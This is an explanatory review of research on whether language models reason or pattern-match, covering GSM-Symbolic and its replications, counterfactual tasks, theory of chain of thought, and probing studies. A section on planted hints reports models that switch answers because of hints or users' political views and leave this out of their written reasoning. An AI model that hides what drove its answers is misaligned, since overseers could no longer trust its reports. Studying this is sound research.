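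The successful models also gave similar internal representations to all the pairs that led to the same intermediate symbol. This is much like a representation of Texas that both Dallas and Houston activate. So the inference from Dallas to Austin might be pattern matching in this sense and still have two real steps. Anyone who adopts this definition can't simply contrast pattern matching with reasoning in steps.

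Chang and colleagues describe two ways a learner could go beyond the coverage. It could use a general property of an operation, such as a + b = b + a, or it could reuse an operation in a different position from the one where it learned it. The *Polymer* example looks like the second, but confirming that would require checking the coverage of Claude's training data, and the method for checking coverage works on short inputs of fixed length.

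### Heuristics in people

A model that adds by combining heuristics can still be reasoning, since people use heuristics too. Someone choosing among 85, 94 and 95 as the answer to 36 + 59 may notice that the sum must end in 5 and be more than 90, and stop there. That is sound reasoning, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did something close to it.

People also make mistakes when they rely on heuristics. Grzankowski and colleagues discuss the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many people answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Early or smaller language models often made the same mistake. The mistake doesn't show that people can't reason about the Bible, because someone who uses a shortcut on one question may still be able to reason without it.

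The comparison is limited because most people can find the mistake in a question once they are told it contains one, and someone who doubts an estimate can do the sum on paper. Kambhampati's demand for proof from first principles is too strict, since few people could prove that column addition works. But it is reasonable to expect a reasoner to have some way of noticing that a heuristic has failed and of doing better. A model that writes out its work has more chance to do this than one that answers in a single step, provided the written steps affect the answer.

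General methods also use narrow rules. Column addition relies on a memorized table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. It is general because the same few rules, applied in order, handle numbers of any length. Llama instead adds up the support its heuristics give to different answers, and it would need many more neurons to cover larger numbers. A critic may fairly call this procedure shallower than a schoolchild's, but it is still very different from Ned Block's machine, which looks up stored replies.

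### Settling the claim for one task

High accuracy doesn't always show how a model reaches its answers. In one of Chang and colleagues' tasks, a single input affected the answer in two ways. After very long training on nearly every possible combination, a model reached 96% accuracy, but it still kept a separate representation of the intermediate result for each value of that input instead of forming a single one.

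The best evidence comes from changing an intermediate result inside the model. If the model uses the proposed method, its answer should change to the one the method gives with the new value, as it did when California replaced Texas. This has to work across a wide range of problems, including some that the training data doesn't cover, and not just on a few examples chosen because they came out well. The change should also have no effect on the answer where the proposed method would not use that result.

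By this standard, critics who use "pattern matching" to mean recall are wrong about how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers, and so is anyone who thinks it carries the 1. Critics who mean a combination of heuristics are right, as far as the traces show. Whether such a combination counts as reasoning still depends on the definition of reasoning.

For longer problems, it is much harder to tell from a model's internals whether it is pattern matching. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that understanding the traces took a few hours of human work even for prompts of tens of words, while a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers.

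## Tests that change the wording or numbers of a problem

Researchers can test for pattern matching without looking inside a model by rewriting a problem so that it looks different but needs the same method. If you can work out how many apples Ann has after buying 2 more, you can also do it when Ann is renamed Priya, the apples are changed to marbles, or the problem mentions that it is Tuesday. A system that relies on resemblance to familiar problems may fail on some of these versions, so a drop in score suggests that it was matching patterns rather than using a general method.

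### Measuring invariance

A model shows invariance if it gives the same answer when someone changes a problem in ways that do not affect its logic. Højer proposes a measure of how far a model falls short of this. Let x be a problem, t(x) the same problem after a harmless edit t, and κ(· | x) the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs. The model is invariant to within ε if, for every such edit,

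TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

TV stands for total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. Suppose a model gives the answer 7 a probability of 0.90, the answer 3 a probability of 0.06 and all other answers a combined 0.04. Changing the name Ann to Priya shifts these probabilities to 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The differences are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, so the distance is 0.10. If no harmless edit to any problem produces a larger distance, ε is 0.10.

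A model that answered 7 to every problem would have an ε of 0, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Højer defines it for the next token, but it works better for final answers. A model that starts its working with the person's name should write "Priya" after the change, yet this correct response would count against the model.

Changing the numbers also changes the correct answer, so researchers can at most require the model to be right as often as before. Most studies compare scores even when the correct answer stays the same, but scores can hide a lack of invariance. If new names make a model fail ten problems it used to solve and solve ten it used to fail, its score stays the same.

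### GSM-Symbolic

In the best-known study of this kind, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test into templates. In one question, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, so the tube must have held 14 balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with blanks and has rules for filling them in so that the answer still makes sense. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 sets of 100 questions. They gave each of the 25 models eight worked examples, and each model wrote out its steps before answering.

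Most models did worse on the new questions than on the originals. Their scores also varied from set to set, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma2-9B, although every set required the same reasoning. Changing the numbers had more effect than changing the names.

The researchers also made the questions harder. In one original question, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. In a harder version, the price drops again to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, and any bill above $10 gets a 25% discount, so the answer is $18.

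In a further version, the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

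The scores of four of the models, in percent, show how much the results varied:

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two conditions added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (Microsoft) | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-27B (Google) | 92.0 | 88.3 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

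The drops of "up to 65%" mentioned in the study's summary are in percentage points, and the largest was for Phi-3-mini, one of the smaller models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that models turn every number into an operation because they learned from problems in which every number mattered. For instance, models tended to treat "discount" as an instruction to multiply, whatever the context. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question, all without the extra clause, often made little difference. From these results, the researchers hypothesize that current models are not capable of "genuine logical reasoning".

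The results gave uneven support to such a general hypothesis even before anyone rechecked them. GPT-4o did as well on the new names and numbers as on the originals, and o1-preview handled the two added conditions. For the best models, almost all the evidence for the hypothesis came from the problems with irrelevant clauses.

### Chance and larger numbers

A score on 100 questions is a rough estimate of a model's long-run success rate on such questions. If a model gets 74 right, that rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 82%. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, an ICLR Blogposts article by Desi Ivanova and two colleagues, applies this to the chat version of Llama 3 8B, which scored 74% on the original questions. Its scores on the 50 new sets ranged from about 69% to 81%, no more variation than chance would produce. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference between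 the original and new questions was not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain it. Three models did significantly worse on the new questions and one did better. Taken together, the models showed a decline, but the evidence for it was weak.

Ivanova and her colleagues also found that the template about the toys could never produce the original question, because it requires at least 100 toys in total and at least 85 bouncy balls, where the original had 62 and 14. Models make more mistakes with longer numbers. The article in ICLR Blogposts estimates that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this problem right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones, but 82.1% with the template's numbers. This 4.5-point gap comes from one template, but it is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall.

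Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that the statistical test wrongly treats reasoning as a coin toss on each question. A pupil who can do every primary-school problem and no secondary-school ones would score 50% on a test with ten of each, but new names wouldn't change which ones she gets right. The researchers therefore expect a true reasoner that solves a problem once to solve it again whatever names appear in it. Gemma2-9B did not do so, even when the numbers stayed the same. They accept that their results are not statistically significant under their critics' assumptions.

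Mirzadeh and colleagues' reply is a good argument about invariance, because harder arithmetic can't explain a change in accuracy when only the names change. But it holds models to the standard of a reasoner who never makes mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues admit that people make them, though they believe this happens very rarely on problems this easy. A model that fails the standard is less dependable than a careful pupil, but it may still have used the right method on the problems it solved.

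Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. Their analysis accounted for some questions being harder than others regardless of the names and numbers in them. Eight models did significantly worse on the new versions. Twenty such tests should produce about one false positive by chance, and after a correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still did significantly worse, falling from 60% to 39.7%.

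The other models may still have been affected. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which would be surprising if the changes made no difference. But this is weaker evidence than 20 independent results would be, because the models all answered the same 100 original questions and many are closely related. The chat version of Llama 3 8B lost 7 points, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. With so few original questions, a real drop of that size is hard to distinguish from chance.

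Długosz and colleagues also checked the numbers in the whole set and found them larger than in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range didn't increase significantly. They measured the load of numbers in a question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers. In the toy problem, 31, 8, 9 and 62 give about 5.1. A new version with 74, 52, 38 and 290 would give 7.6. Once they accounted for this load, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

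They then changed how the eight models had to answer. When phi-2 wrote a short program and a computer did the arithmetic, it did about as well on the new questions as on the old ones. So phi-2 could usually work out which sums to do, and mostly had trouble doing them. In five of the eight models, the drop from the old questions to the new ones was not significant under any of the four alternative formats. For two of those five, Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, the only explanation the researchers could find was patterns learned in training.

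The format of a test can affect scores more than the names and numbers in it. When Długosz and colleagues tried to reproduce the original procedure, some models' scores on the 100 original questions differed from the published ones by as much as 22 points. They suspect that later versions of the models or small differences in the prompts caused this. They tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and didn't test the effect of irrelevant clauses.

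Leaked questions could also produce a drop, as Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves suggest. For example, a model might be able to work out 80 of the 100 original questions and remember the answers to 5 of the others. It would score 85 on the originals and about 80 on new versions. The drop would come from the 5 answers it recited, even though it worked out the other 80.

### Clauses that might matter

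None of this explains why models' performance drops when irrelevant clauses are added to a problem. Ivanova and her colleagues found that the drop was significant for all 25 models, and they called it the most interesting result for the debate about reasoning.

A replication in March 2026 examined the added clauses. Apple had not released its questions, so the replicators had Claude Opus 4.6 add a clause to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the published examples as a guide, which yielded 945 usable questions. They tested the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper came out, along with Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Scores fell almost exactly as they had in the original study.

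The replicators then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check whether each clause was truly irrelevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 as irrelevant. On those questions, the models scored at most 2 points lower than without the clauses, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

One of the rejected clauses stated that a later review had downgraded 3 of Qasim's baskets from three points to two. If the question had credited him with 10 three-pointers, an answer key that ignored the clause would give 30 points. The correct total would be 27, from 7 three-pointers and 3 two-pointers, so the key would mark a model wrong for giving the right answer.

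One clause that passed described a 15% discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, in a question about a smaller order. If the customer buys 20 anchors at $30 each, the price is $600. A model that applied the discount just because the question mentioned it would answer $510, which is not a sensible reading of the question. The tested models seldom made this kind of mistake.

Oliver's kiwis fall between these two. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so 190 is correct. But people usually mention a detail for a reason, so a reader might guess that the small ones don't count. Some of the published mistakes are harder to excuse. In one problem, Liam buys school supplies that "now" cost $291 in total, prices were 10% lower last year, and the task is to find what he should pay now. The model o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90, which is last year's price.

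The replication included the same GPT-4o that had lost 32 points in the Apple study, so better models can't explain why the drop disappeared. With 117 questions, the replicators could have missed a drop of a few points, but not one of 32.

However, the filter may have removed too much. A language model was used to label which clauses were clearly irrelevant, and it may have rejected the ones that tend to confuse language models. The remaining questions would then be easy for the models under test, and the drop would disappear even if those models were matching patterns. The replicators also had Claude Opus 4.6 label the clauses, and it accepted 36% where GPT-5.5 accepted 12%. Agreement between the two was only 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The drop disappeared with either model's labels. But if two strong models label the clauses so differently,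 it would be better to have people decide which ones matter, ideally people who haven't seen the models' answers.

A simpler check, suggested in the ICLR Blogposts article, would be to tell the model that some of the information may be irrelevant. If the model subtracted the small kiwis because it treated the remark about them as a hint, it should then stop, but it probably wouldn't if it turns every number into an operation.

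After the replication, the original result is weak evidence about reasoning. At least for GPT-4o, most of the fall seems to come from questions where using the extra information was reasonable, though mistakes like the one about Liam's shopping show that some of it came from real confusion.

### Changing the rules

Other researchers change the rules of a task and tell the model the new rules. Here a good reasoner should give a different answer, while a system that recites familiar answers should give the old one.

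*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on altered versions of 11 tasks, including addition in other number bases. In base nine, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second column from the right stands for nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 15 in base nine, you start with 7 + 5, which is twelve, or one nine and three left over. You write 3 and carry 1, and the answer is 43, where in base ten it would be 42. The method is the same in both bases, but anyone who relies on memorized base-ten sums will get the base-nine answer wrong.

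When GPT-4 wrote out its steps, it got 98.2% of two-digit sums right in base ten and 38.6% in base nine. It hadn't simply missed the instruction, because it was right 90% of the time when researchers asked which number comes next in base nine, where 28 is followed by 30. It did better in base eight (60.2%) and base sixteen (74%), which are common in computing, than in bases nine and eleven, which are closer to ten. GPT-4 also decoded messages with shifted letters more accurately when the shift was a common one.

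The results for chess were even worse. GPT-4 correctly classified four-move openings as legal or illegal 87.8% of the time. When the knights and bishops swapped starting squares, its accuracy fell to 53.6%, barely better than guessing, although it always identified the pieces' new positions correctly. Accuracy fell less on logic problems, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when Wu and colleagues rewrote the premises to contradict common sense and asked whether a conclusion followed. Rules such as modus ponens apply equally to false premises, so GPT-4 wasn't relying on logic alone, but it still answered most of the questions correctly.

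GPT-4's accuracy on the base-nine sums rose from 38.6% to 88.4% when the prompt included 16 worked examples, with no retraining. Memorized base-ten sums couldn't produce that improvement. Wu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy" and that a model can do some of each.

Addition shows how the two can mix in people as well. Adults who do column addition rely on a table of one-digit sums for base ten. In base nine they would have to work out each entry as they went, so they would be slow and make mistakes. Wu and colleagues suspect that people would do well given enough time, but they didn't test this. They also point out that some of their altered tasks may be harder than the originals. A musician asked to name the seventh note of a tune in an unusual key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes two steps instead of one.

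Some models later than GPT-4 (2023) have the same weakness. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained by reward. On problems with contrary-to-fact rules, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.2%, compared with 74.8% on a comparison set, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 36%, compared with 64.2%. So training by reward doesn't remove the weakness in models of that size. These scores are a poor guide to how the far more capable models that proved theorems in 2026 would do.

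*Absurd World* (2026) describes a test designed to avoid the difficulty that Wu and colleagues ran into. The test changes a task's rules without changing its complexity, and it separates the symbols, actions and rules so that researchers can see which of them causes a failure. The paper contrasts this with a benchmark named after Alice in Wonderland, in which only the numbers change. A typical problem asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has 3 brothers and 2 sisters. The answer is 3, because Alice is one of them. According to *Absurd World*, leading models could break down completely on such problems when the numbers changed, but the benchmark doesn't show which part of the task was responsible. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, by Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, extends this kind of testing to reasoning models, using natural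 variations of simple problems.

### From scores to mechanisms

A drop in accuracy shows that something about the change affected the model's answers. Before concluding that the model matches patterns, a critic has to rule out harder arithmetic, original questions that leaked into the training data, and a sensible reading of an unclear question. Arithmetic slips should disappear when a computer does the sums, as they did for phi-2. If the original questions leaked, the model should do no better on new questions of the same kind than on the altered ones. A misunderstanding should clear up once the instructions are explicit.

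The wrong answers can also be informative. A model that adds 27 and 15 in base nine and gets 42 has probably used its base-ten habits. If it gets 44, it may have used the right method and slipped. Two models with the same score could therefore work differently.

A steady score doesn't rule out a memorized template, which would get every version of the toy problem right, because GSM-Symbolic builds its questions from such templates. The main test can therefore detect a model that remembers particular questions, but not one that has learned their form. Irrelevant clauses make the task harder for a template, though a model could learn a shortcut for those too, such as ignoring any remark about last year's prices. A steady score doesn't rule out heuristics either. Researchers traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku when it adds and found that it combines two heuristics, which should work equally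 well whether the problem is about apples or marbles.

The wider the range of changes a model can handle, the fewer shortcuts could explain its success. A model that handles new names, larger numbers, irrelevant remarks and unfamiliar rules must have something that works like a general method over that range. To find out what it is, researchers still have to change the steps inside the model and see whether the answer changes too.

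## Whether the written reasoning steps do any work

A reasoning model may write pages of steps before it answers, often in text that reads like someone thinking aloud. One version of the claim that models only mimic reasoning is that these steps imitate reasoning while the model produces its answer some other way. To test this, researchers have to ask whether writing steps lets a model compute more, whether the content of the steps matters, and whether the steps accurately describe what determined the answer. These questions can have different answers, because a model could depend on its steps even if they misdescribe how it reached its answer.

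### The computing power that steps add

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a long list gives the two cups that someone swaps at each turn. You can follow the ball by updating its position after every swap. A transformer that answers immediately has to process the whole list in the same number of layers however long it is. If it writes down the ball's position after each swap, each run of the network needs only the last position and the next swap.

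Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much difference this can make. Their results depend on how the number of written steps grows with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, which circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
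| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Every problem that requires keeping track of a fixed number of states, such as the five cups |
| A power of n, such as n<sup>2</sup> | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is a power of n |

The difference between the top row and the others depends on standard conjectures that few computer scientists doubt. If these conjectures are true, no transformer that answers without writing out steps can solve the cup problem for lists of every length.

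To prove that written steps help, Merrill and Sabharwal had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Each written token records one move of the machine. To make the next move, the transformer must look up what the machine last wrote in the current cell. This is difficult because attention computes averages, so cell 3 appears as 3/10 after 10 moves but as 3/30 after 30. The proof pairs 3/10 with 1/10 and 3/30 with 1/30, then rescales each pair to a standard length. Both pairs have the ratio 3 to 1, so they become identical and the transformer can match them.

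*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results still tend to place transformers without written reasoning steps inside TC<sup>0</sup>. With no limit on the number of steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine.

These theorems count against the mechanism claim that written steps are mere decoration, because the network couldn't solve some problems without those steps. But the theorems concern idealised transformers, and they prove only that suitable parameters exist, not that training finds them. Højer accepts that steps make a model more powerful but denies that it reasons, because it is still trained to produce the most likely next token, an objection that more computing power wouldn't answer.

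### Training on the wrong steps

The proof does not require the steps to make sense in English. *State over Tokens* (2025) distinguishes "reasoning tokens", which carry a computation from one run of the network to the next, from "reasoning text", the same tokens as an English reader understands them. The model could need the tokens to reach its answer even if the text were misleading.

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether the meaning of the steps matters at all. The group includes Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, who describes language models as doing approximate retrieval. They trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The steps came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* always explores next the cell with the lowest value of

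f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start to that cell and h is the number of rows and columns still separating it from the goal. A cell 4 moves from the start, with 3 columns and 2 rows to go, has f = 4 + 5 = 9. Because the algorithm has exact rules, a program can check every step that a model writes.

Some models learned from 500,000 mazes with only the correct paths. Others also learned from the A* steps for each maze, and a third group learned from A* steps for a different maze followed by the correct path for the original one. On new mazes of the same kind, the models scored 10.0% with no steps, 79.9% with correct steps and 83.3% with swapped steps. Models trained on another type of maze and tested on cave-like mazes with open chambers scored 62.1% with correct steps and 95.4% with swapped ones.

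Reward training made the models more accurate without making their steps more valid. The model trained on swapped steps improved from 83.3% to 99.5% accuracy on the original type of maze, though none of its correct answers followed a valid search. In one model trained on correct steps, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with valid steps fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

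So in these models, most of the benefit of writing steps didn't depend on how the steps described the maze. That supports a mechanism claim about the models, though the mechanism is unclear. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati compares them to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), his group objects to calling these tokens thoughts.

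The same article mentions a 2024 study in which strings of dots worked in place of readable steps. The dots can only help by giving the network more places to compute in parallel. They can't help in the way Merrill and Sabharwal describe, because a row of dots is the same whichever cup the ball is under.

But showing that a model can do without meaningful steps doesn't show that models with meaningful steps ignore them. When the model that had learned from correct steps found a path through a maze of the familiar type, its search had no errors 97.7% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues think this should be 100% if the meaning of the steps matters. That is too strict, because a student can miscopy a line of her working and still get the right answer. Their better evidence is that the link between correct steps and correct answers weakens on harder problems. In a test of mazes that needed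 longer searches than any in training, the figure fell to 51.8%. They claim only that written steps needn't be meaningful, not that they never can be.

### Changing a step inside the model

A more direct test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes to match. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) did this with problems made of invented names in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* For example, a prompt might state that Blick's teacher is Dorn, Dorn's neighbour is Fesk and Mipo's neighbour is Tarn. Asked for the neighbour of Blick's teacher, the model writes "Dorn" as a step and answers "Fesk".

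The researchers left the written word unchanged but replaced the model's internal activity at that word with its activity from a run in which the step was "Mipo". If the model uses the step, it should now answer "Tarn". This test is stricter than checking only whether the answer changes, since almost any damage to a network can change its answer.

In Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed to the predicted one in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same replacement was made at a random position. Changing the original fact in the prompt worked in 83% of cases, so the written steps affected the answer nearly as much as the facts themselves. The effect was weaker in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, where the rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step problems.

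These results contradict the idea that written steps never affect the answer. But the tasks were simple lookups and the prompt told the models to write each step, so the rates may be quite different for mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports on a 2025 study of larger open models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

Whether a step matters also depends on how hard the question is for the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts the answer from the model's internal activity. They also cut the chain short and made the model answer at once. For the third method, another language model judged from the text so far whether the first model had reached an answer.

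On MMLU questions, which mostly require recalling facts, the probe could often identify the answer of DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B near the start, long before the text revealed it. The text still read as though the answer were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, the probe began close to chance and improved as the model wrote. For DeepSeek-R1, it improved at almost the same rate as the reader of the text. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the models as soon as the probe was confident, they saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

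The charge that the answer comes from elsewhere is therefore often right about easy questions. Someone who already knows the capital of France could also write a page of deliberation before answering "Paris". On hard questions, the model's answer usually isn't settled until it has written some of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that sudden realisations and changes of direction, signalled by phrases such as "wait", occurred almost only in responses where the probe's reading also shifted sharply, which suggests that they aren't merely theatrical.

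### Planted hints

Even steps that affect the answer may leave out something else that affected it. To test for this, researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Suppose a model answers B, but switches to C when the user says he thinks the answer is C. If the model then argues for C without mentioning the user's remark, its steps are not a faithful report of why it chose C.

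*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the results of the best-known study of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not evidence of an honest one.

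Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models with openly available parameters. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted it better than its size did. The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are classified. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between studies mean little.

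Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, set a stricter standard. Mentioning a hint isn't enough for them, because the steps must also state the decision to act on it. In one of their scenarios, a county board votes on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model has evidence of the user's political views. The researchers measured how often an answer follows those views without the steps recording the decision:

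silent rate = (share of answers that follow the user's views) × (1 − share of those whose steps say so)

If half of all answers follow the user's views, and the written steps include an acknowledgment of this in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the user's views without acknowledgment.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the same words were in the user's message. The gap was 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model also had a higher silent rate when the evidence came from a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed that difference in silent rates by at most 7 points. So the same model can give a fairly complete account of one influence and leave out another, depending on where the influence came from.

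Unfaithful steps also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models given ordinary questions sometimes justify answers that come from an unstated bias, or use plainly illogical shortcuts to simplify a problem. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) warns that getting models to mention hints more often may not make their reasoning more faithful, since a model could mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

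### False reports and real reasoning

People also give false accounts of how they reached a conclusion. A doctor may recognise a rash at a glance and then justify the diagnosis with a list of textbook signs that she never went through. Her account is wrong, but it doesn't follow that she guessed. A manager who rejects an applicant because of his accent may sincerely explain that the applicant lacks experience, and this false account hides a bad reason. You can't tell what actually led to either decision just from knowing that the account is false.

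Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false account of how it added 36 and 59, but the method it actually used worked. Even if a model's written steps are not a faithful report, a critic who claims that no reasoning took place still needs evidence about the process that produced the answer.

Hint studies give some evidence of this kind. If a model switches to answer C only because of a hint and then justifies C with chemistry, the chemistry didn't cause the switch. That supports a mechanism claim about that answer. But the rates cover only questions where the hint changed the answer, so they don't measure how often the written steps produce the answer when there is no hint. Following a hint can also be reasonable, because a user who suggests an answer may have relevant knowledge. In that case, the fault is that the written steps leave out the user's suggestion.

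The role of the written steps is harder to study in the strongest models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw steps of their reasoning models, according to Quanta Magazine. When an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in May 2026, the company released a summary of its chain of thought that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. Such a summary can show that the argument is sound, but not what the model wrote or whether its answer depended on what it wrote. The researchers Quanta interviewed accepted that findings about smaller open models may not apply to the newest ones.

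### The mirage study

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that written steps are patterns from the training data and fail once a problem differs even moderately from that data. To control exactly what a model had seen, they trained models from scratch on strings of letters. The two main operations were shifting each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR, and moving the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem required two operations in a row, and the models learned to write the intermediate string before the answer.

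When the test problems used the same pairs of operations as the training data, the models got 100% right. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs, leaving out the one that moves a letter twice. On the missing pair, the model wrote the correct intermediate string every time but gave the correct final answer only 0.01% of the time. Given APPLE, the model would correctly write PPLEA but then shift the letters, as in training, and answer CCYRN instead of PLEAP.

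In another test, the researchers asked the model to do the two operations in the reverse of the order it had learned. It got every answer right but every intermediate string wrong. It had evidently kept to the order it knew, which gives the same result for these two operations.

These mistakes are good evidence of copying because they are the ones a copied pattern would produce. But the training data also made them more likely. Whenever the first operation moved a letter, the second was a shift, so the model could solve those problems without using the second instruction. A little further training fixed the failure, and the model learned the missing pair quickly when it appeared in about 1.5 of every 10,000 examples.

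Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem to support their view:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The term Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The theorem is correct, but it gives only an upper limit. For a pair of operations that never occurred in training, Δ is 1, so the limit is at least 2B. Since the error can't exceed B, the theorem is consistent with a model getting every new problem right or every one wrong.

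The usual objection is that results from such small models don't carry over to large ones. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke discusses a version of the study whose model had about 600,000 parameters, and doubts its results would hold for models with billions. He also argues that reasoning requires choosing between options and changing direction, typically in human language, while the letter problems only require following instructions. He points out that Zhao and colleagues never compare the models with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own field.

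Requiring a choice between options is too strict. The man who remembers the rain and concludes that the streets are wet is reasoning, though he considers no alternatives. The point about size was a good one, but Zhao and colleagues partly answer it in the current version of the study. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters from scratch and found the same pattern. They also further trained two existing models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 8.52% and 0.01% on a new combination of familiar operations.

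But the larger models had learned the letter problems from the same kind of narrow data. After training on problems with two operations, both scored 0% on problems with only one, which should be easier. They had apparently learned to write two steps whatever the problem asked for. This is a weakness of narrow training, but we can learn little from it about how a model trained on many kinds of problem uses written steps. A better test would be to explain the two operations to a large model in plain English, without further training, and then ask it to combine them.

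The study supports the reliability claim that narrowly trained models fail on combinations absent from their training data. The particular mistakes those models made also support a claim about their mechanism. To extend either claim to reasoning models in general, Zhao and colleagues would need to know what those models were trained on, which they acknowledge the developers keep secret.

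## Reliability claims and "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles to avoid questions that had leaked into training data. They could choose the size of each puzzle and check every move with a program. The models solved the small puzzles but none of the large ones. Many readers took this as proof that the models don't reason.

### Four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on one of them, with the largest disk at the bottom. You have to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks this takes at least 2<sup>N</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for 3 disks and 1,023 for 10.

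In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers stand in a row with a gap between the colours and must swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the gap or jump over one checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is Blocks World, the stacking task Kambhampati also used.

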